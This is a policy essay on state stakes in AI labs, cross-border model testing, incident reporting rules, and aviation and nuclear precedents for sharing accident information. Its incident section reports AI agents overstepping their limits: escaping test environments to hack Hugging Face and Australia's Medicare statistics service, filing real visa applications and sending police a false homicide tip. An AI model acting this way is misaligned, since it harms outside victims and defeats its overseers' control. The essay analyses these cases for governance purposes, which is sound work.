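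Some governments in the network are already close to this position. France has an evaluation institute and a public investment bank that owns shares in Mistral. Singapore's sovereign wealth fund GIC invested in Anthropic in 2025, and Singapore's institute helped lead the network's joint tests, one of which used a Mistral model. Canada plans to put public money into Cohere. There is no sign that other members have trusted these institutes less, and all three wrote for the network's 2026 series on open questions in evaluation. The Canadian institute urged evaluators to disclose any relationship with the developer.

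That record is reassuring, but it is limited evidence. Mistral's models are not capable enough for a hidden flaw to cause much alarm, GIC's holding is small, and the network has mostly discussed methods. If the US government took a stake in OpenAI, it would become clearer whether other governments trust a part-owner's tests of the most dangerous models. The stake would do the most harm if a rule also had American agencies test first, because other governments would then have to rely on Washington's word during the weeks when a lab can most easily change a model. Washington could reduce the doubts by separating the officials who hold the shares from those who run the tests, or by letting foreign institutes test at the same time.

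### Britain's agreement with Canada

Two days after the reported reversal, Britain and Canada renewed their 2024 AI partnership. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) says the two institutes will regularly exchange information on frontier capabilities, new risks and evaluation methods, and explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. They will share sensitive reports through channels of the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. They will also work on compatible security standards that could lead each country to recognize the other's practices.

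Britain had been signing such agreements all year, so the date of this one is weak evidence that it was a reply to Washington. Britain deepened its partnership with Australia's institute in May and issued a joint statement with Germany at the end of June (AISI). Five Eyes channels also include the Americans, so using them is an odd way to escape American influence. The September dispute may have made both governments keener on the agreement, and it gave them a practical reason to want a partner who might have access to a model when they did not.

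The agreement cannot give the two institutes models to test. Cohere, the best-known Canadian developer, is not at the frontier, and Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American company. If American labs stopped sending models to AISI, the institutes could still pool staff, methods and what they learned about models after release, when changes are harder to make. While access lasts, coordinated testing would save money if the labs let AISI share its findings with Canada.

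### The EU's power to demand access

The EU can compel access by law. Since August 2, 2026, Article 92 of the AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can do this when the information the developer provides is not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate risks serious enough to affect the whole EU, particularly after a warning from its scientific panel. The Commission must first consult the board of member states. It can then demand access to the model through the developer's usual interface or by other technical means, including the source code.

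A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model it finds dangerous. Companies that signed the EU's code of practice have also promised to run their own evaluations to a set standard. According to a note in the NAAIMES guidance, those evaluations must be reproducible and their results must hold outside the laboratory.

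A lab could not refuse a legal demand from the Commission simply because of a White House request like the one in September. A formal American order, like the export licence requirement in June, would be a harder problem because the company would have to break either American or European law. It would probably obey the American government, which could arrest its executives and seize its computers, and then contest the European fine in court.

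The Commission's power to test models is also tied to the European market. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only to American organizations, so it could say that it never offered the model in Europe. The Commission could answer that Mythos 5.1 is the same underlying model as the generally available Fable 5.1, with different safeguards, and demand to test that model. No court has ruled on this argument. A lab could also delay its European launch until it felt ready for inspection, or not launch there at all, though few would give up a market that size to avoid a test.

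Voluntary access has so far gone deeper than legally compelled access. AISI used to see several versions of models that were not public, with help from the lab's own engineers. A company under legal compulsion tends to hand over only what the law requires and to involve its lawyers. The EU's cybersecurity agency had to wait months for Mythos 5, though most of that wait came before the Commission's new powers took effect. The Commission may also share less of what it learns. The AI Act lets it share confidential information with regulators outside the EU only under an agreement that guarantees adequate confidentiality, and does not require it to share anything.

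A government that wanted both depth and security could keep the voluntary arrangement and hold a legal power in reserve, which is roughly what Narayan hinted at in August. That power would be most useful if Washington bought shares in the labs, because a foreign regulator with its own right to test would not need to rely on Washington's assurances about companies it partly owned. European officials have a smaller conflict of interest of the same kind. The Commission backs the new European Future AI Lab and helps to pay for the computing centres that European developers will use, so American officials could fairly ask whether it would inspect a European model as strictly as an American one.

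## Sharing reports of incidents, and how aviation and nuclear power manage it

An incident report describes something a model has already done, sometimes to people who had no part in testing it, whereas a safety test shows what a model could do. In June 2026, during a training and evaluation exercise inside OpenAI, one of its models got into non-public parts of Australia's Medicare statistics service. *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it had no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Because the lab was American, the Australian government had to hear about the intrusion from abroad or find it itself.

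*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) describes two more cases from that summer. An OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out computer tasks by itself, escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. An Anthropic model gained access to three outside organizations.

### Who must report, and to whom

At the end of 2026 a large American lab faced reporting rules from the EU, two US states and the White House.

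| Rule | Who reports to whom | What they must report | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, to the Commission's AI Office and sometimes national authorities | Serious incidents, such as deaths, serious damage to health or property, and lasting disruption of critical infrastructure | Without undue delay |
| EU code of practice | Companies that signed its safety chapter, to the same authorities | The same, and serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
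| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days, or 24 hours to an authority such as the police if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | Large frontier developers, to the state | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours |
| White House task force's requirement of October 9 | All AI companies, to the federal government | "Incidents involving their models" | Immediately |

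The definition of a reportable incident matters more than the reporting deadline. In California, a lab that loses control of a model must report it only if someone dies or is injured. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises the risk of a catastrophe. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI research institute GovAI, notes that California officials said the Hugging Face breach did not meet the threshold. OpenAI did notify the EU. The brief recommends that both California and the EU cover near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use, which is when the 2026 break-ins happened.

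The federal requirement came out of an episode involving an Anthropic model. Hoefer (2026) recounts in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that Anthropic had asked the model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 visa applications this way, one in May and 19 in August. Another Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September and told the State Department on October 8.

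The next day the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, a new White House task force, announced that AI companies must report incidents and repair the damage. "This notification and remediation process is not optional," they said in a statement that Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, printed in full. The statement cited no law and named no penalty, but it mentioned a memorandum that Trump had signed with the leading labs and has called "morally binding". At its first formal meeting, on October 15, the task force assigned Emil Michael, a Pentagon undersecretary, to build the reporting system but discussed no new rules, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The task force has until about mid-February 2027 to settle its approach. The day after the meeting, federal agencies published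 voluntary advice on handling incidents.

### Which reports reach another country

None of these rules requires the authority that receives a report to pass it to a foreign government. California lets its officials send reports to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies and the federal government. The EU's limits on sharing confidential test results abroad also cover incident reports. The task force's statement does not mention foreign governments, but the task force does expect labs to work with the owners of affected systems, so a foreign company hacked by a model should hear from the lab even if the company's government doesn't.

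The EU depends less on Washington's goodwill than this suggests, because its rule applies to any lab that sells a powerful model in Europe. OpenAI reports to Brussels directly, and one report serves 27 countries. This would still work if the US government owned part of OpenAI and preferred that it not report, since the duty would remain with the company. But the EU's approach relies on the size of the European market. Australia and Kenya have no comparable leverage over American labs, and no AI law in the table required OpenAI to tell the Australian government what its model had done in June.

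Governments have tried to fill the gap, for example through the September call for control of frontier models and the renewed partnership between Britain and Canada. In February 2025 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, published a common form with 29 criteria for describing an AI incident. The form would make reports easier to compare, but it does not ensure that anyone submits them.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

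The two main rivals, the United States and China, have gone furthest in planning a dedicated alert channel. Trump and Xi agreed in May to start a dialogue on AI. On September 20, after meeting Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky 2026, *Bessent*). During Xi's state visit later that week, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for incidents and to hold the next round of the dialogue in November.

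The American and Chinese accounts differ mostly in vocabulary. The White House calls the forum the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) calls it an AI dialogue. The White House fact sheet does not define an incident, according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026).

Bessent told Brown (2026), in *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*, that the talks had covered uncontrolled agents and the use of AI by non-state groups for cyber or biological attacks. He thought Beijing had become more willing to cooperate after Kimi, a Chinese model, sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the dialogue to include an exchange of testing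 methods as well as the alert channel by November.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen that month. Afterwards Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). It is unclear whether the incident channel was working by then. Two days before the meeting, EconoTimes reported that neither side had said who would staff it, what would count as an incident or what should happen after an alert.

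These omissions could make the channel useless in an emergency. If a Chinese agent escaped from a lab and attacked an American power company, officials in Washington would have to decide within hours whether Beijing had ordered it. A prompt warning would help only if both sides had agreed in advance which events require one. The United States and the Soviet Union made such an agreement for nuclear weapons in 1971, promising to tell each other immediately about any accidental or unauthorized incident that could lead to a detonation. Both sides must also be willing to answer. In February 2023 the Chinese defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

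Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, also set a limit on the dialogue, writing that it could not "drift toward global governance". *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) lists mistrust and American accusations of AI theft among the obstacles. Still, Washington proposed the channel even though Chinese state funds own shares in several labs. Bessent's reason was that both countries have powerful models that could cause harm beyond anyone's control, which would be true whoever owned the labs.

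### Why a lab or its government might keep quiet

People can use an incident report as evidence against the company that wrote it. Anyone harmed by Anthropic's false homicide tip could quote the company's own account in a lawsuit. A bank choosing between two labs might prefer the one that has disclosed nothing. A full explanation of how an agent escaped its test environment could also help someone else's agent escape, or show a rival where a lab's security is weak.

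A lab might also fear prosecutors abroad. Breaking into a computer is a crime in most countries, but prosecutors usually have to prove intent. That would be hard if nobody told the agent to do it. Regulators have an easier task. According to a Bloomberg report relayed in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), the European Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic over the summer's break-ins and could open them in December or January. Both companies had disclosed the incidents themselves and voluntarily given documents to the AI Office. The office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information in October. The Commission wanted to know, among other things, whether the agents had hit any organization based in the EU.

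The Commission says it has only sent these requests and is still assessing the replies. Its legal case is uncertain because the AI Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources think the Commission could still treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks.

Other labs will probably notice that disclosure led to an investigation. Suppose a regulator would fine a lab €300 million for a lapse it reported, and €600 million for the same lapse if the lab hid it. A lab that cared only about money would report the lapse if it thought the chance of discovery was above one in two. If the regulator cut the fine for reported lapses to €60 million, the lab would report if it thought the chance was above one in ten. GovAI proposes trying a "safe harbour" of this kind for early and candid reports. It also wants better ways to identify which company's agent did something,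 and these would raise the chance of discovery.

A regulator that forgives every reported lapse gives labs little reason to prevent lapses. The Commission would also look weak if it ignored the first known cases of agents hacking outsiders. And hiding an incident is risky for a lab if the victim keeps logs, as Hugging Face would have.

A government may hold back a report to use a newly discovered software flaw before others fix it, to avoid embarrassment over a system it bought, or to protect a national company from a foreign regulator. Owning shares in the company would add little to the last motive. If a lab with annual sales of $30 billion paid the maximum European fine of 3% of sales, it would lose $900 million, and a government with a 5% stake would bear $45 million of that. Pride in a national champion is a stronger motive, and the US government already sides with American labs against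 European rules without owning any of the labs.

### How aviation separates investigation from blame

Airlines and aircraft makers also fear lawsuits, lost sales and prosecutors, yet their governments routinely share evidence after a crash. The rules are in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation, to which nearly every country belongs. Governments adopted the annex in 1951. An investigation usually runs as follows:

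1. The country where the crash happened notifies the countries that registered, operated, designed and built the aircraft. For all but small aircraft, it also notifies the UN's aviation agency.
2. It leads the investigation or delegates it to another country. Each of the notified countries may send a representative, who can bring advisers from the airline or manufacturer, inspect the wreckage, see the evidence and attend the reading of the flight recorders.
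3. The investigators issue a preliminary report within 30 days.
4. They send a draft of the final report to the countries that took part, which normally have 60 days to comment. If the investigators reject a comment, they must attach it to the report when the commenting country asks them to.
5. They publish the final report, within a year if possible.

Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the sole purpose of an aviation accident investigation is to prevent further accidents. Courts and prosecutors run their own proceedings, and investigators must not give them cockpit recordings or witness statements unless a competent authority decides that disclosure matters more than the damage to future investigations. Annex 13 also covers serious incidents, in which an accident nearly happened.

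Aviation began reporting near misses in their own right because of a crash in Virginia in December 1974. A TWA airliner descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly avoided crashing. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA. The US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), set up a confidential reporting scheme in 1975 and soon handed it to NASA, because pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA removes names before it publishes anything. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. The scheme has collected about two million reports.

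The US task force on AI resembles the arrangement that failed. One of its leaders, Andrew Ferguson, also chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which can sue companies over deceptive claims about their products. The EU's AI Office likewise both receives incident reports and investigates the companies that send them.

Annex 13 works less well when a state has something to hide. In January 2020 Iran's Revolutionary Guards shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran, killing 176 people. Iran denied responsibility for three days and did not have the flight recorders read until July, in Paris. In March 2022 an aircraft of the state-owned airline China Eastern crashed in southern China with 132 people on board. American investigators helped read the recorders despite bad relations between the two countries. But in 2025 China's regulator refused to publish the findings, saying they could endanger national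 security and social stability. State ownership may have contributed to that refusal, but so may the Chinese government's usual secrecy.

### Safety cooperation during the Airbus and Boeing dispute

The subsidy dispute between allies over Airbus and Boeing is a cleaner test. The United States and the EU signed an aviation safety agreement in June 2008, while each had a WTO case pending against the other. The agreement came into force in May 2011, the month the WTO's appeal judges ruled on the subsidies to Airbus.

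Under the agreement, the regulator in the manufacturer's home market examines a new design in full. The other regulator relies on most of its findings, checks new or unusual features and points where the two sets of rules differ, and then issues its own certificate. This is close to mutual recognition, in which one authority accepts another's tests in place of its own, but each regulator keeps the right to re-examine a design and to ground an aircraft. The two sides also share data on accidents and incidents.

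American and European regulators went on cooperating even over the aircraft in dispute. Washington had complained about European loans for the Airbus A380, but the regulators certified it on the same day in December 2006. They also certified Boeing's 787 on the same day in August 2011, although it had benefited from some of the American support that the EU was challenging.

Technical cooperation survived the dispute partly because it did not depend on trade officials. Airlines on both sides wanted aircraft from both makers, and neither maker could have sold its planes across the Atlantic without the certificates. US trade officials who wanted to punish Airbus could use tariffs instead. In January 2026, though, Trump threatened to cancel the certification of Canadian-built aircraft because Canada had not yet certified some American business jets. Officials soon said that he did not mean planes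 already in service. Governments can therefore use certification as leverage in trade disputes, even with allies, and the threat alone gives other countries a reason to rely on their own inspectors.

### The 737 MAX

The worst strain on the system came from a safety failure at Boeing. A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed on March 10, 2019, killing 157. In both crashes, a flight-control function called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false readings from a single sensor. Foreign regulators grounded the aircraft before the FAA did.

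| Date in March 2019 | Who acted |
| --- | --- |
| March 11 | China and Indonesia ordered their airlines to stop flying the MAX. The FAA told other regulators that the aircraft was still airworthy |
| March 12 | Singapore, Australia, Britain and then the EU's aviation regulator closed their airspace to it or grounded it |
| March 13 | Canada banned it, citing satellite data that showed similarities between the two flights. The United States followed hours later |

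Rivalry better explains China's delay in clearing the Boeing 737 MAX to fly again than its speed in grounding it. China was the first to ground the aircraft, during a trade war with the United States, but close American allies without that motive grounded it a day later. The FAA cleared the modified aircraft in November 2020, and the European regulator did so ten weeks later, while the EU's tariff on Boeing aircraft from the subsidy dispute was still in force. China waited until December 2021, and Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with it until January 2023.

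The crashes damaged trust in the FAA. European officials, who had largely relied on its assessment of MCAS, said they would examine Boeing's designs more closely in future. Ethiopia sent the flight recorders to France instead of the United States. But regulators still cooperated in other ways. The FAA invited nine foreign and regional regulators, including China's, to review how it had approved the flight controls. Their October 2019 report found that the FAA had not properly understood MCAS. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge.

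In December 2022, American investigators complained on their own website that the final report of Ethiopia's investigation said too little about the crew's performance. Ethiopia's government owns Ethiopian Airlines, and Boeing is the largest American exporter of aircraft, so each side could suspect the other of protecting its own country's company. Because both sides had seen the same evidence, outsiders could compare their arguments.

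If a European regulator suspected that an American model was dangerous, it could order the lab to withdraw the model from the EU without waiting for Washington, much as Europe closed its airspace to the MAX. Such an order would not remove copies of an open-weight model from private computers. It also would not have stopped the break-ins of 2026, because the agents were running inside labs and were not on the European market.

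### Telling the neighbours about a nuclear accident

A reactor at the Soviet Union's Chernobyl plant exploded early on April 26, 1986. Two days later, workers at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden found radioactive particles that had not come from their own reactors. The Soviet government announced the accident that evening, after Sweden asked about the source.

Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident five months after the Chernobyl explosion. If an accident releases radioactive material that could cross a border and affect another country's safety, the government responsible must immediately tell the countries at risk, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency. It must give the time, place and nature of the accident, and then supply data on the release and the weather. The Soviet Union signed on the first day. The convention contains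 no rules on how to build or run a reactor, which helped governments with very different nuclear industries accept it quickly.

The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident has no inspectors or penalties, and each government judges for itself whether its accident could matter abroad. In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive metal, at levels too low to harm anyone there. No government reported an accident. In 2019 a large group of scientists concluded that the most likely source was Mayak, a reprocessing plant owned by the Russian state nuclear company Rosatom. Russia denied it. Other countries could work out roughly what had happened only because radioactive material can be detected thousands of kilometres from its source.

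Security restrictions can also obstruct a warning. In 2021 the French company Framatome needed an American waiver to share technical help with damaged fuel at Taishan, a Chinese nuclear plant owned mainly by the state company CGN. Washington had put CGN on its Entity List in 2019. CNN reported that Framatome, in its request, had warned US officials of an "imminent radiological threat". China replied that a handful of fuel rods had leaked and that the plant was operating normally. Six weeks later the operator shut the reactor to inspect it. An American AI lab could face a similar licence problem if it tried to explain a dangerous flaw to a listed Chinese lab, such as Zhipu.

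### What nuclear operators tell one another

Operators share much more information with one another than their governments do. In September 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio, and the crew dealt with it in time. The operators of Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which had the same type of reactor, never received a clear warning. In March 1979 a valve stuck open there too, and part of the core melted. American power companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations that year to inspect one another's plants and circulate lessons. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) argues that the companies accepted its discipline because another accident anywhere could have destroyed the industry.

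After the Chernobyl accident, the idea spread to the rest of the world. Operators from the Soviet bloc and the West founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in Moscow in 1989, and every company that runs a commercial nuclear power plant now belongs to it. Teams of engineers from other members spend two or three weeks at a plant, watch its staff at work and give the operator a confidential assessment. Since the 2011 Fukushima accident, WANO has aimed to review each plant every four years.

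Many members of the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) are state-owned, including Russia's Rosatom, China's two largest operators and EDF, which the French government bought outright in 2023. Governments also help their reactor builders win sales abroad. Russia, for example, lent Bangladesh about 90% of the cost of its first nuclear plant. WANO has held together despite this state involvement. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Ukraine's operator moved from WANO's Moscow centre to its Paris one, but both countries' operators remained members.

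The drawback of confidentiality is that the public cannot tell whether a plant has ignored its reviewers. TEPCO, the Japanese company that owned the Fukushima plant, belonged to WANO but had not protected its reactors against a large tsunami. TEPCO was a private company at the time, and in 2002 it had admitted falsifying inspection records for years. Its falsified records and Boeing's deception of the FAA are good evidence that private companies conceal things for much the same reasons as state-owned ones.

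Nuclear operators also have less to lose than AI labs from sharing incident reports. A power company in France rarely competes for customers with one in South Korea, so neither loses business by telling the other about a mistake. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete for the same customers worldwide. Aviation is a closer comparison, since Airbus and Boeing compete directly and governments had to require them to cooperate.

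### Which of these conditions AI has

Accidents in aviation and nuclear power are hard to hide, but AI incidents can often go unnoticed, even by the company responsible. Anthropic took about four months to discover the first of its model's visa applications. A victim who notices an intrusion may have no way to tell whether a criminal or a lab's agent was behind it. Better records of what agents do, and some way to trace agents to their developers, could eventually help outsiders detect AI incidents, as Swedish radiation monitors helped reveal the Chernobyl accident in 1986.

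Governments have no AI treaty like Annex 13 or the nuclear convention, and the Trump administration opposes what Kratsios called "a globalist scheme of control". That objection applies more to common rules than to a duty to warn, which is all the nuclear convention imposed. Washington has already accepted that principle in its talks with Beijing. If those talks produced a clear definition of an incident, other countries could copy it. Agreement may take a disaster, however, since the world had run nuclear power plants for three decades before Chernobyl led governments to agree on prompt warnings.

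California exempts labs' incident reports from its public-records law, and the EU must protect business secrets, but labs have little protection from the authorities that receive their reports. Pilots in 1975 feared the same sequence of disclosure, demands for documents and a planned investigation.

It is harder to judge whether AI labs share a reputation as nuclear operators do. Germany decided to close its nuclear plants after an accident in Japan, and a disaster at one AI lab could likewise bring strict laws for all of them. But customers who lose confidence in one lab can switch to another, so a lab can also gain from a competitor's accident. The leading American labs have taken a step towards confidential exchange through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members agreed in 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities and threats. Because it is a body of American companies,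 the Forum cannot link labs in rival countries the way WANO linked Soviet and Western nuclear operators.

In both industries, governments exempted military accidents from the duty to share reports. The Chicago Convention covers only civil aircraft, and the nuclear convention makes reporting of accidents involving weapons voluntary. The EU's AI Act similarly exempts systems used only for military purposes. Government contracts could therefore affect incident reporting more than government shareholdings. If a lab's agent escaped while working for the Pentagon, the lab might have to treat the incident as a military secret, even if the agent had attacked a hospital in an allied country and the government owned no shares in the lab.

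## Forms of state backing that partners might accept

A government with power over a lab can order it to keep an accident secret, but can also order it to stop training a model, admit inspectors or warn another country. Some researchers think this power would make international agreements on AI easier to reach and keep.

### The argument for state control

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) comes closest to a full defence of this view. Forethought, a research organization, studies how societies could manage very advanced AI. Its note concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. It tentatively favours a project that several democracies, including the United States, would sponsor and oversee. The case for state control has four steps:

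1. Only governments can sign treaties, and other countries will believe a promise about AI only if the government can make its labs keep it.
2. A government that controls its labs can halt a training run or open a data centre by giving an order, without waiting for a new law or a court.
3. If the labs no longer compete with one another, the government can slow them all down without handing the market to whichever lab cheats.
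4. Foreign governments then have one office to call and fewer sites to watch.

Forethought puts most weight on the freedom to slow down, because it thinks being able to pause for even a few months at a time as AI begins to improve itself could be hugely valuable. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) likewise proposes that a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies carry out the largest training runs, alongside an international agency and an agreement on chips.

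Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, describes what a US government project would need to be safe, without saying whether the government should start one. Her list includes fixed thresholds for pausing, a board of technical experts that Congress would empower to block new training runs, and a team working on ways to check that countries comply with future treaties. For emergencies, she suggests copying CRITIC, an American alert system created in 1959 that, in its first year, cut the time urgent intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

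All of this assumes control, which a 5% shareholding would not provide. Senator Sanders's plan for half of each large lab comes nearer.

### Why control might not help

A government can usually make promises for companies it does not own. Private companies made most ozone-depleting chemicals, but governments agreed in the 1987 Montreal Protocol to phase the chemicals out, then passed laws that bound the producers. International inspectors have visited private chemical plants since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997. *Introducing Plan A*, an essay on a July 2026 scenario from the AI Futures Project, likewise relies on joint US-Chinese regulation. The June order against Anthropic showed that Washington can already stop a lab within hours. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* explains that China has even less need to own its labs because officials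 can steer them through registration, purchasing and access to computing.

State control also does not guarantee that a government will keep its word. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then expanded a secret weapons programme in which the state ran every laboratory. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed tainted meat, and Russia admitted the truth only in 1992.

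A state that owns a company may also want a weaker agreement to protect its investment. When governments negotiated the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty between 2000 and 2003, Japan's finance ministry owned about two-thirds of Japan Tobacco. Mary Assunta and Simon Chapman (2006), in *Health treaty dilution*, concluded that Japan had successfully pressed for looser, more optional wording. Germany and the United States also resisted strict rules although they owned no tobacco companies, so ownership was probably one motive among several.

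Secrecy is a more serious objection, because state projects on powerful technology tend to shut out even friendly countries. British scientists helped build the first atomic bombs, but in 1946 Congress banned sharing nuclear weapons information with any foreign country. Close cooperation resumed only in 1958, after Britain had built its own bomb. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) warns that without early agreements against secrecy, countries may be unable to trust one another not to run hidden AI projects.

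A national project could also speed up the race it was meant to control. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers merging all Western labs and leans against it, mainly because a merger would concentrate so much power. China would probably respond by speeding up and trying harder to steal the models. Washington might also find it harder to pause if it justified the project as a way to beat China. That justification is likely, since a congressional commission on China called in 2024 for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI first.

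State control would therefore help most after rivals had agreed on a limit and needed to carry it out quickly. It does little to help them reach an agreement, and until they do, it gives each side more reason to fear the other.

### Shares without influence

If the aim is only to share AI profits with the public, a government can hold shares and give up most of the power that normally comes with them. Norway is the usual model. It invests its oil revenue through a fund worth roughly $2 trillion, which owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares. The fund may not hold more than 10% of any company's voting shares. It votes, but publishes its votes five days before each shareholders' meeting, so companies can see what the Norwegian state wants.

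Foreign governments have mostly welcomed investment from Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which does not seek to control companies, but its decisions to sell can still offend them. In August 2025, the fund sold its shares in the American machinery maker Caterpillar because Israel was using the company's bulldozers to destroy Palestinian property. The US State Department said it was "very troubled", and in November Norway's parliament suspended ethical exclusions while the government reviewed the rules.

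In 2007 China's new state investment company paid $3 billion for a non-voting stake of just under 10% in Blackstone, an American investment firm. Senator Jim Webb asked for a delay on security grounds, but the purchase went ahead.

Unease about such purchases led 26 countries with state funds to write the Santiago Principles in 2008, with help from the International Monetary Fund. Under these 24 voluntary rules, a fund should invest on financial grounds and disclose any other motive. It should also publish its approach to voting its shares, keep its managers independent of politicians, and avoid using privileged government information when competing with private investors. Members assess their own compliance, and nobody can punish a breach.

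The principles probably reassured some governments, but Western banks also badly needed capital that year, and state funds were supplying it. Recipient countries kept tightening their own controls. Since 2018, American security reviewers have been able to examine even a small foreign stake in a company with critical technology if the investor gets a board or observer seat, access to confidential technical information or a say in important decisions. Officials worry more about these rights than about the size of the holding.

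The Alaska Permanent Fund, which OpenAI took as its model, belongs to the group that promotes the principles. But Alaska spreads its money across thousands of investments, and Norway's fund invests only abroad. An American fund made up of shares in a few American labs would depend heavily on their success. Foreign governments would have more to fear from Washington's desire for those labs to win than from the fund's shareholder votes.

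### Rules for state-owned companies

Many governments own companies that they want foreigners to treat as ordinary competitors. The OECD's guidelines on state-owned enterprises, which date from 2005 and were last revised in 2024, ask governments to give these companies no advantage in borrowing, taxes or public contracts. They also ask ministries to publish any public duties they impose on a company and to stay out of its daily management. The guidelines are voluntary, and they do not cover stakes of less than 10% that independent managers such as pension funds hold for the state, so a passive 5% stake in an AI lab could fall outside them.

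Singapore made a similar promise in a binding treaty, its 2003 free-trade agreement with the United States. It agreed not to influence the decisions of its state-owned companies, except by voting its shares in ways the agreement allowed, and to publish a yearly report on its holdings. A few months later the US government let a Singaporean state company buy Global Crossing's undersea cables. American officials still insisted on security conditions, so the treaty probably eased their commercial worries more than their worries about spying.

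The OECD guidelines also ask governments to separate the officials who manage state ownership of companies from those who regulate those companies. A law barring the Commerce Department, which runs CAISI, from holding the lab's shares would reduce the conflict between owning a lab and testing it. The Treasury or an independent fund could hold the shares instead, and CAISI's director could have a fixed term and a duty to publish test results by a set date.

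Telecommunications offers the closest precedent. In 1997 dozens of governments promised through the WTO that their telecoms regulators would be separate from every company they regulated, including state-owned ones. This separation did not prevent favouritism. In 2007, when the German state owned nearly a third of Deutsche Telekom, German legislators exempted new networks such as the company's high-speed lines from normal regulation. The European Commission sued, and in 2009 the EU's highest court, which Germany did not control, protected Deutsche Telekom's competitors by ruling against Germany. A similar separation for CAISI would have no such court to back it, and the officials on both sides would still work for the same president.

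### Labs with several owners

If several governments own a lab together, none of them can easily use it against the others. Supporters of a joint AI lab often cite Airbus. France and West Germany agreed in 1969 to build an airliner together, and their aircraft companies set up Airbus the following year. A Spanish company joined in 1971 and a British one in 1979. Each country made part of every aircraft, which gave it jobs and some protection against being pushed out. The arrangement satisfied the partners but not the United States, as the long WTO dispute over Airbus showed.

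Uranium enrichment is a closer match for AI because the technology is dangerous as well as profitable. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany agreed in 1970 to develop it together through a company called Urenco, supervised by a committee on which each government has a veto. The United States was reassured enough to license a Urenco plant in New Mexico in 2006, even though the British and Dutch governments each owned a third of the company. But the joint work also led to a serious leak. In the 1970s A. Q. Khan, an engineer at a Dutch subcontractor, took centrifuge designs to Pakistan, which used them to make nuclear weapons.

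Forethought based its proposal on Intelsat, the satellite organization that the United States and other Western countries founded in 1964. The nine founding members of its "Intelsat for AGI" would be the Five Eyes countries, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea.

| Feature | Forethought's proposal |
| --- | --- |
| Ownership | 52% for the United States, 15% shared by the other eight founders, 10% for countries that agree not to train frontier models, and 23% for sale |
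| Ordinary decisions | A simple majority, so the United States could decide alone |
| Major decisions, such as releasing a model | Two-thirds of the votes and six of the nine founders, so any four partners could stop Washington |
| Data centres | Half in the United States, with switches that let the leaders of every founding country shut them down |
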